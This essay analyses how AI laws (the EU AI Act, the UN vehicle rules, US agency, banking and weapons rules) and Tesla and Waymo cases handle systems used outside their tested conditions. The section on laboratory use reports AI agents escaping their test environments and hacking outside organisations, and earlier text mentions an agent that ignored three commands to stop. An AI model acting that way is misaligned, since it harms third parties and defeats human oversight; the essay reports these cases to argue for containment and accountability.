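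The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the accuracy found in tests, any known circumstances that could lower it and, where appropriate, how well the software works for particular groups. This is much of the information that developers of AI agents often left out in 2025. Another article requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors in its surroundings.

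Providers must also make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". Yue's agent would have failed the last requirement, because it carried on after three commands to stop.

The same article names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. This is a modest requirement, and a provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual. A training exercise with planted errors would probably work better, since in the process-plant experiment, warning people that the aid could be wrong worked less well than letting them see it fail.

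Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the rule also puts too much responsibility on the provider. Automation bias depends partly on the system's design and partly on the context in which people use it. The software company can change the screen, but only the city decides how much time a caseworker has for each claim. They also argue that a duty of awareness is difficult to enforce, since an authority would have to establish what overseers were aware of.

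As the deployer, the city must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and check that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

None of this clearly obliges the city to measure the software's accuracy on its own residents. Suppose the provider tests the software in ten cities of equal size and accepts an average wrong-refusal rate of up to 5%. If the rate is 3% in nine cities and 20% in the tenth, the average is 4.7% and the software passes. If the instructions give only the average, officials in the tenth city could follow them exactly and wrongly refuse one applicant in five. The required monitoring might eventually reveal this, but only if enough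 people appeal.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If the city starts using its housing software to decide disability benefits, a purpose for which the provider did not assess it, the Act treats this as a substantial modification. The city becomes the legal provider of the modified system and needs its own risk management, tests and documentation.

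The rule also covers systems that were not originally high-risk. If a company sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the chatbot's supplier never intended, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out such a change.

This puts the duty to test on the organisation that widened the permitted domain. But that organisation may be the least able to carry it out, because a recruitment firm cannot inspect the model inside the chatbot. It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to change the chatbot's purpose. A company that builds a screening tool on the chatbot very probably has changed it, but it is harder to say whether a manager has done so by pasting in three job applications on a single occasion.

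The rule does not apply when conditions change but the software's purpose stays the same. If the city's population changes, or the city starts to receive claims in a new language, the software is still used to decide housing benefit. The city must monitor the software, but it does not become the provider or have to repeat the provider's tests.

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. National authorities can examine the files later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

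### Approval for self-driving cars

The UN regulation relies much more on a check before release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes its main requirements. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling risks in design, production and use. It must also present a safety case that uses evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must cover the operational design domain (ODD) of each driving feature. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, store data about their driving and report safety problems to the authorities.

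The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, a higher standard than matching the average driver. The regulation does not express this standard as a crash rate, and no new model could drive far enough before approval to prove its fatal crash rate, so the authority has to judge the argument in the safety case instead.

The regulation's effective date is uncertain. On 8 July 2026, Connected Automated Driving expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. New regulations under the relevant 1958 UN agreement normally take effect only after member countries have had six months to object, which would mean early 2027.

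The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. The UN forum prepared a parallel text for countries outside it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The parallel text has similar requirements, but each country has to put them into its own law. At a meeting in January, the US representative announced plans to publish the draft for public comment. The Chinese representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

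Countries in the 1958 agreement generally accept one another's approvals. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that accept approvals from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country with snowy winters may therefore rely on an assessment by officials elsewhere, and it would depend mainly on the written ODD to tell whether the evidence covers snow.

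### US agencies and vendor systems

M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year, until April 2026, to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the real-world results it expects. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality, likely effects and reassessment schedule. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep people accountable for decisions and offer a way to appeal.

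The memorandum covers cases where a vendor refuses to share its model or data. The agency must then test the system another way, such as by running its own cases through it and checking the answers. This rule is useful for any deployer. For example, a benefits office could test a system on a sample of old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows, and find that the system wrongly rejects 20% of them, without seeing the source code.

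An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. Limited pilots are also exempt under certain conditions. This lets an agency learn from a small trial, but it could also let the agency keep extending the trial to postpone the full assessment.

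### Weaker guidance for banks

In a 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7, US banking regulators told banks to validate their models, have qualified people challenge them independently, and review each one at least once a year. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the letter with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance keeps several sound ideas. It warns that even a good model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. A bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider analyzing the new use and its limits further, and should review its existing controls. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, although the vendor may withhold code and data. Validation "generally occurs" before first use.

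But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads to an unsafe practice or a breach of law. The lack of enforceable standards lets banks concentrate on the models that matter most. However, a supervisor who finds an untested model may have to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe, without having the test results meant to reveal whether it was.

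SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, the models whose behaviour in new conditions is hardest to predict, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these models, it refers banks to their general risk controls. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

### Testing autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has the most demanding description of realistic testing, requiring the military to test autonomous weapons under realistic operating conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Designers must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but the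 directive does not specify what levels are appropriate.

The emphasis on opponents matters because they cause distribution shift deliberately. An enemy will look for the conditions in which a weapon fails, whereas fog does not form in response to the limits of a car's cameras. Suppose a drone recognises tanks correctly in 95% of cases on a test range. An enemy who learns that it relies on the shape of the gun barrel can cover the barrel with branches the following week.

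Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Changes require new tests, and a variant needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. Some systems don't need this review, including certain operator-supervised defences against sudden attacks.

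Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to conduct these reviews transparently and limit the use of waivers. The directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. Human Rights Watch called for national law and an international treaty with prohibitions and regulations, since the department can change its own directive.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people use "autonomous weapon" to mean quite different things. The duties described here are those in the 2023 text.

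### Exceptions for urgent need

All three US instruments allow exceptions for urgent or critical needs. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would obstruct critical operations. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it.

Delay can do serious harm in an emergency, so a complete ban on exceptions would be hard to defend. But emergencies tend to involve unusual conditions, such as a new enemy tactic or a sudden change in the housing market, in which old evidence is least likely to apply. The best answer to this is in the bank guidance, which suggests that a bank using an unvalidated model pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people they affect, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. These precautions reduce what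 can go wrong while testing is postponed.

### Few numerical thresholds

None of the five instruments sets a general maximum error rate. The AI Act requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them. The UN regulation refers to a competent driver, and Directive 3000.09 refers to weapons that work as their operators expect.

This is partly unavoidable, because a single error rate could not suit both software that sorts job applications and software that detects heart attacks. A legal limit could also become outdated, or encourage providers to choose test cases that help them pass. Regulators can set numbers more sensibly for a narrow product, such as the diabetic eye test.

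The law sets no number, so it matters more when the provider chooses its threshold. A provider that chooses after seeing the results can pass almost any system. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers to set thresholds in advance. It does not require them to publish the thresholds, so a deployer would have to ask for them in the contract.

### General-purpose models

Most of these duties depend on a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. The AI Act therefore regulates such models separately. Their developers must document them and give certain information to companies that build products with them. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. These risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can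 examine such a model itself, with help from independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August 2026.

These duties address disasters better than ordinary failures in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that deletes one person's email is unlikely to count as a large-scale risk, and tidying an inbox is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act's duties for deployers also exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The strictest duties would therefore not have applied to Yue's case at any level, even in Europe after 2027.

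Under the European Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. An agent is also subject to the high-risk duties if its intended use is on the list of high-risk uses. But the same agent may book hotels and screen job applicants, and only the second task would make it high-risk. A deployer therefore needs a record of what its agents do to know when its own duties change.

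### Use inside laboratories and the research exemption

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, if they release it at all. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this internal use a legal question. During tests, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. The developers had permitted the agents to act only inside those environments, so the agents' actual domain was far wider than the permitted one.

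The Commission responded in October by asking both companies for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the new powers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission's scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

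By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiries the first test of how the Commission enforces the rules.

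The dispute concerns two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before anyone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulated environment. It is not obvious whether an agent that unexpectedly leaves a simulation is in such a trial, because nobody intended to run one.

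Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the first exemption is narrow because the word "sole" excludes a model that staff also use for legal work or programming. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, without defining either. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

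This suggests two tests for AI work: its scale and its purpose. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would probably count as science, but improving the training process for the next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that neither test is conclusive. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its size, and a finding about how models learn may later improve a product.

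Article 2(8) is the better argument for the companies. If a company was testing a new model that nobody yet used for real work, the test fits the exemption closely. The argument is weaker if customers or staff were already using the model. On Pistillo's reading, a company puts a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU, and the exemption then ends. The Act's explanatory text also states that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but such text can only help interpret an article, not override it.

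Some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Timing may also complicate the case, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began in August.

Exempting tests is reasonable because developers should look for dangerous abilities before release, and they may look less if every test carries the duties of a finished product. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing a model alongside a paper may end the research exemption and expose academic researchers to duties they did not expect.

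But laboratory work is treated leniently because its effects are expected to stay in the laboratory, and these agents hacked organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. A sensible rule could exempt the experiment from product duties but require the developer to show beforehand that the containment suits the agents' abilities. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models, whether or not a court would call that use research.

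### What a risk assessment should require

The five instruments and their critics agree on the outline of a good process. Somebody states the purpose, tests the system before use, makes sure that a person can intervene, watches the results and tests again after important changes. No single instrument contains everything a deployer needs, but together they suggest what a risk assessment for autonomous use should include:

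- **The conditions of use**, in terms that staff or software can check, beside a separate list of the conditions in the tests. Any difference between the two lists needs an explanation.
- **Results for each important condition and group**, with the number of cases and a threshold set before the tests.
- **A test on the deployer's own cases**, as M-25-21 requires even for closed vendor systems. A deployer that cannot run one should start with a smaller use.
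- **Foreseeable misuse**, including uses that the developer forbids and attempts by others to make the system fail.
- **Evidence that oversight works**, such as the share of planted errors that staff catch at their normal workload, and a trial of the stop function.
- **The changes that reopen the assessment**, including new users and settings as well as new software.
- **A plan for monitoring and reporting**, with the result at which the deployer restricts or stops use.
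- **An independent reviewer** who can refuse approval, and a written reason and an end date for every exception.
- **Containment during tests**, including who outside the organisation could be harmed if it fails.

### Prior approval, later penalties and fixed limits

The rules differ on whether an authority should approve a system before use or punish its maker afterwards. Approval can prevent the first accident, and it is most useful when a failure would be fatal or irreversible. But it depends on officials who understand the evidence, and it delays good systems along with bad ones. An approval also goes out of date when the software or its surroundings change, which is why the UN regulation also requires reports on how systems perform on the road.

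Penalties imposed after deployment let companies start sooner and choose their own precautions, but they deter careless deployment only if somebody is likely to discover it. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion could skip tests that cost €2 million. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €30 million. If the authorities had a 5% chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most €1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the tests. Incident reports and access to logs make discovery more likely, and may deter careless deployment more than a higher maximum fine would.

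The other disagreement is over whether rules should set fixed limits or targets for results. A fixed limit, such as the maximum speed in the EU rules for cars that park themselves, is easy to check, but a fixed rule can also require a precaution that doesn't work. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. In the experiments reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey, working in pairs did not reduce automation bias. Separate checks may do better than joint ones, but the rule sets no target for how many false matches the checkers must catch.

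A target for results, such as driving as safely as a competent driver, leaves engineers free to find the best method and still applies when the technology changes. But evidence about rare failures arrives slowly, so it takes time to tell whether a system meets the target. Fixed limits are therefore most useful early on, when there are few results to judge, and an authority can relax them for each new condition as evidence accumulates.

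## How limits on automated vehicles have been enforced

A fixed limit is useful only if something stops people or software from exceeding it. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to certain kinds of road, but the company relied on drivers to comply. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can keep all of them off a type of road within hours. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Tesla would have had to restrict a feature that customers had paid for, whereas Waymo loses only the rides it would have provided.

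### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S ran under a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. The truck was turning left across a four-lane highway, and the car was travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot on. Neither the car's driver nor the software braked. The truck driver should have given way, but the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes hard constraints on Tesla's Autopilot, which the software enforced, from soft constraints, which were instructions to the driver. For example, Autopilot would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt. The type of road was only a soft constraint, set by Tesla's manual, which limited Autosteer, the part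 of Autopilot that steers, to "highways and limited-access roads", which vehicles enter and leave by ramps.

The Williston road had ordinary junctions where trucks could cross, and Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. The manual's warning limiting Autopilot to "highways" was also poorly worded. The road was called US Highway 27A, so a driver who had read the warning could reasonably have thought that Tesla allowed Autopilot there. Another passage in the manual made it clearer that "highways" meant those with entry and exit ramps.

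Tesla's software used data about the type of road to cap the car's speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available. It treated US-27A as a "preferred" road, where it allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. On a two-lane road earlier in the trip, it allowed no more than 5 mph above the speed limit.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It showed seven visual warnings, six of them followed by a chime, and each time the driver could reset the sequence by touching the wheel. The NTSB found that the probable causes of the crash were the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways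 Tesla advised against.

### The safety board's recommendations

In nonbinding recommendations issued in September 2017, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). It also asked the regulator, NHTSA, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so (H-17-38).

Tesla had already updated its software in September 2016 to warn drivers earlier when they took their hands off the wheel. After three warnings, the software disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The timing of the warnings now depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In February 2020 Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, said that the other five carmakers had replied to the recommendation and Tesla had not.

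NHTSA had also investigated the Williston crash and found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. Carmakers had not designed the automatic brakes of that period to respond to crossing traffic. The finding meant that the brakes worked as intended, but it did not settle whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot where trucks could cross.

NTSB's 2020 report on another fatal Tesla crash, in Mountain View, California, again listed the operational design domain as a safety issue, along with insufficient federal oversight. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks several of the board's requests as closed, but not its request that NHTSA verify the safeguards. It also notes that there are no performance standards for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars and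 added more warnings and checks on drivers through a software update.

### The Key Largo crash

Card Sound Road, near Key Largo in Florida, is a mostly unlit two-lane road with several bends. It did not meet the conditions for using Autopilot in Tesla's manual, but Autopilot still worked there. On 25 April 2019, 19 months after the board's recommendation, George McGee was driving a Model S there with Autopilot on.

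The software capped the speed at 45 mph because the road was not a highway. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cap, and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

According to the mostly undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Tesla later explained that the detections came from software running in shadow mode, which could not brake or steer.

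McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car. In a strikeout, Autopilot switches itself off because the driver is inattentive. He often cancelled the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded these strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The lockout was a hard constraint but a weak one, because a driver could cancel it in seconds.

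### The Benavides verdict

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, after settling separately with McGee. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on roads it was not designed for, monitored a driver's attention only through the steering wheel, and did not brake for the parked SUV. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find that the lack of road restrictions was a design defect, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

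In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. This was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Most lawsuits over Tesla crashes end before a verdict, and Fortune (2025) reported that courts often dismiss them or the parties settle.

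### Tesla's case

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding and not watching the road. He had driven that route dozens of times and knew that he had to brake for the stop sign himself. He also accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

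Tesla also argued that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign and crash. The argument is convincing about McGee's speed but less so about his attention, because Autopilot could keep the car in its lane while he looked down. A driver who has to steer may be less willing to search the floor for a phone. Still, nobody can show what McGee would have done, and one of the experts conceded that any opinion on this would be speculation.

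Tesla's other main argument was that geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved places, was not normal practice in 2019. More than 70 car models offered driver assistance, and by Tesla's count only the Cadillac CT-6 used geofencing. Tesla considered the CT-6's system a different kind because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Missy Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that other carmakers were already using geofencing, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

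Even if Tesla's count is right, the rarity of geofencing doesn't show that it was difficult. The car capped the speed on Card Sound Road, so it had information that the road was not a highway. It could presumably have used that information to keep Autopilot off there, even though Tesla says its system depended on cameras and lane markings and was not built around maps.

Tesla also said that restricting Autopilot would deny drivers a safety feature and reduce the data it could collect to improve the system. The safety argument deserves weight if Autopilot makes ordinary driving safer on the roads where it would be restricted. But Tesla's own manual advised against using Autosteer on those roads, so the company would need to show that the manual was too cautious before claiming that the restriction would make drivers less safe.

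### What the verdict does and does not establish

The verdict shows that a written limit may not protect a company that leaves drivers to enforce it. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee admitted his mistakes and the manual contained the right warning. Other carmakers now have a financial reason to enforce their own limits.

The verdict does not establish a legal duty to restrict every driver-assistance system to its operational design domain. The jury heard three arguments about design and one about warnings, so the damages do not show how much the missing road restriction mattered to the jurors. Florida law also required them to judge the car by the technology of 2019. A verdict does not bind other juries, which may see a similar crash differently.

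The incentive is also weaker when the victim is the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla, even if the same design contributed to the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In a brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that liability for leaving out uncommon features will discourage companies from introducing new safety technology. The worry is reasonable, because a company that offers no driver assistance could not face this claim. But the claim about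 road restrictions was that Tesla should have enforced a limit it had written itself, which is a smaller demand than inventing new technology.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If it won't, they ask it to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

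### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it restricted its fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

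The car had detected the danger but responded badly. Waymo could reduce the risk before correcting the response by keeping its cars away from places where they might encounter that danger. It also did not have to rely on thousands of owners to read a warning.

Like the delivery robot's limit on air temperature, though, the restriction was indirect, because rain and maps are only a guide to where water will collect. A burst water main could flood a fast road on a dry day, and a car that reached the water might still drive on. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

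### Waymo's two freeway restrictions

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after adding "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

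On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
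|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area, after freeway driving has resumed |
| 19 May | Second restriction |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Software update begins |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
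| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the new software |

The May entries suggest that Waymo restored permission too early. Its first measures addressed the failures it had just seen, in which cars missed signs for planned road closures. Better information about where closures are can reduce such failures, but it does not teach a car what to do when it meets a row of cones, so the cars were still unprepared for the lanes in California.

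A company should therefore lift a restriction only after it has tested the fix on variations of the original failure. In this case, the company would have had to test lanes closed by signs, cones or barriers in more than one city, with other hazards nearby. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter a closed lane on fewer than one in 1,000 approaches, it would need 3,000 approaches without an entry, by the 3/n rule, and these should include each type of closure.

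Repeated failures at the same roadworks would be much weaker evidence, since cars with identical software tend to make identical mistakes. Five of the incidents recorded in April happened on one day, and all seven recorded in May also happened on a single day. One unfamiliar site can therefore cause several failures before anyone steps in, so a fleet owner needs a way to restrict all its cars quickly.

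The second, more thorough fix improved the software's recognition of construction zones and made it give them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone, which limits the damage if recognition fails again. Waymo let its remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. The recall report includes no test results for the new software, so outsiders cannot tell whether 25 June was late enough.

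Waymo had a strong safety record on city streets when these problems occurred, but its published crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they were not evidence that its cars could handle freeway roadworks. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver, so cars across the fleet had been allowed to drive in conditions for which they had not been validated.

### California's permits

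To run driverless cars on California's public roads, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). When it applies to offer the cars for public use, it must describe their operational design domain and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The DMV can suspend a permit if the cars prove unsafe, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023, the same month a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

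The state adopted new oversight and enforcement rules for heavy and light vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules' emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

A permit can stop a company from starting to operate in conditions it has not described, but the DMV still relies heavily on the company's own description. A domain that includes freeways, for example, may leave it unclear whether an unusual row of cones is covered. The permit system also leaves out Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, because a person is supposed to supervise them, even though Autopilot has had the most visible problems from unenforced limits.

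### What a recall adds

A recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has to notify NHTSA and fix the vehicles for free. When the manufacturer owns the fleet and updates its software remotely, it doesn't have to bring the cars into a garage. In both of Waymo's recalls, the company had restricted its cars before it reported the defect, so the main practical effect of the recalls was to put the failures on the public record.

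Without the two reports, outsiders might not have known that Waymo had restricted freeway driving and then restored it too soon. A recall brings further duties. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo, requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones.

Recalls work less well for enforcing limits in advance, because they come after something has gone wrong and require someone to classify the problem as a defect. NHTSA can take years to make that decision, as its unfinished investigation of Tesla's cameras in poor visibility shows. A manufacturer may also argue that a car used on the wrong road worked as designed and that any fault lay with the driver.

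### The Stay in Your Lane Act

A US Senate bill, the *Stay in Your Lane Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would remove much of that argument. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 17 December 2025. It would require each manufacturer to define the conditions in which its system is designed to function safely, send the definition to NHTSA and publish it. The manufacturer would also have to keep the system from operating outside those conditions or face civil penalties.

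The bill covers any system that steers and controls speed together for a sustained period, so it would include Autopilot. If it had been law in 2019, Tesla could not have advised drivers against using Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road while leaving it available there. Tesla would have had to block the feature on such roads or declare that it worked safely on them.

Manufacturers might declare a broad domain. The bill defines "safely" as presenting no more than an "inconsequential risk", which should discourage exaggeration, but it does not require manufacturers to submit test results with their declarations. NHTSA might therefore discover that a declared domain was too wide only after crashes. The bill would be much stronger if it required manufacturers to publish the evidence for each main condition.

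Sudden changes in conditions also pose a practical difficulty. A car can check whether it is on a freeway before it starts Autopilot, but fog may form while the car is already driving itself. A strict ban on operating outside the domain would then require an instant handover or stop, which could be more dangerous than slowing down over several seconds. The bill does not specify how its ban would apply to this transition.

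A rival House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would also put a definition of the operational design domain into federal law. It covers only systems at Levels 3 to 5, which do the driving themselves within their permitted conditions, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So it would not have covered Autopilot in either Florida crash.

Some senators worry more about too many rules than too few. At a hearing in February 2026, Ted Cruz argued that differing state laws could slow American companies and let China take the lead, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026). A single federal rule on enforcing declared limits could partly address this concern, since manufacturers would have to satisfy only one definition.

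The Stay in Your Lane Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act*. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What made enforcement possible

Four things helped Waymo enforce its limits. It owned the cars, so it could withdraw them from a road without anyone else's consent. It had logs of what happened on each trip. It could update the whole fleet's software and maps remotely. It also had a legal duty to report defects, which made it harder to fix a problem without disclosing it.

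Tesla collected data from its cars, could update them remotely and had to report defects, but it did not own the cars and lacked the incentives that come with ownership. Waymo answers for its own crashes because there is no driver to blame, whereas Tesla could attribute a crash to the driver. Limiting the roads where Tesla's system could be used would also have annoyed paying customers. Tesla could still have imposed such a limit, so ownership makes enforcement easier but is not strictly necessary.

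Logs also help only if someone uses them. McGee's 23 strikeouts were on record, but Tesla did not restrict his access in response. Investigators may struggle to get the data, too. After the Williston crash, the safety board needed Tesla's help and proprietary software to read the car's records. Electrek reports that in the Benavides case, Tesla denied having certain crash data, which an outside researcher later recovered. The judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations.

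Other AI products have fewer of these features.

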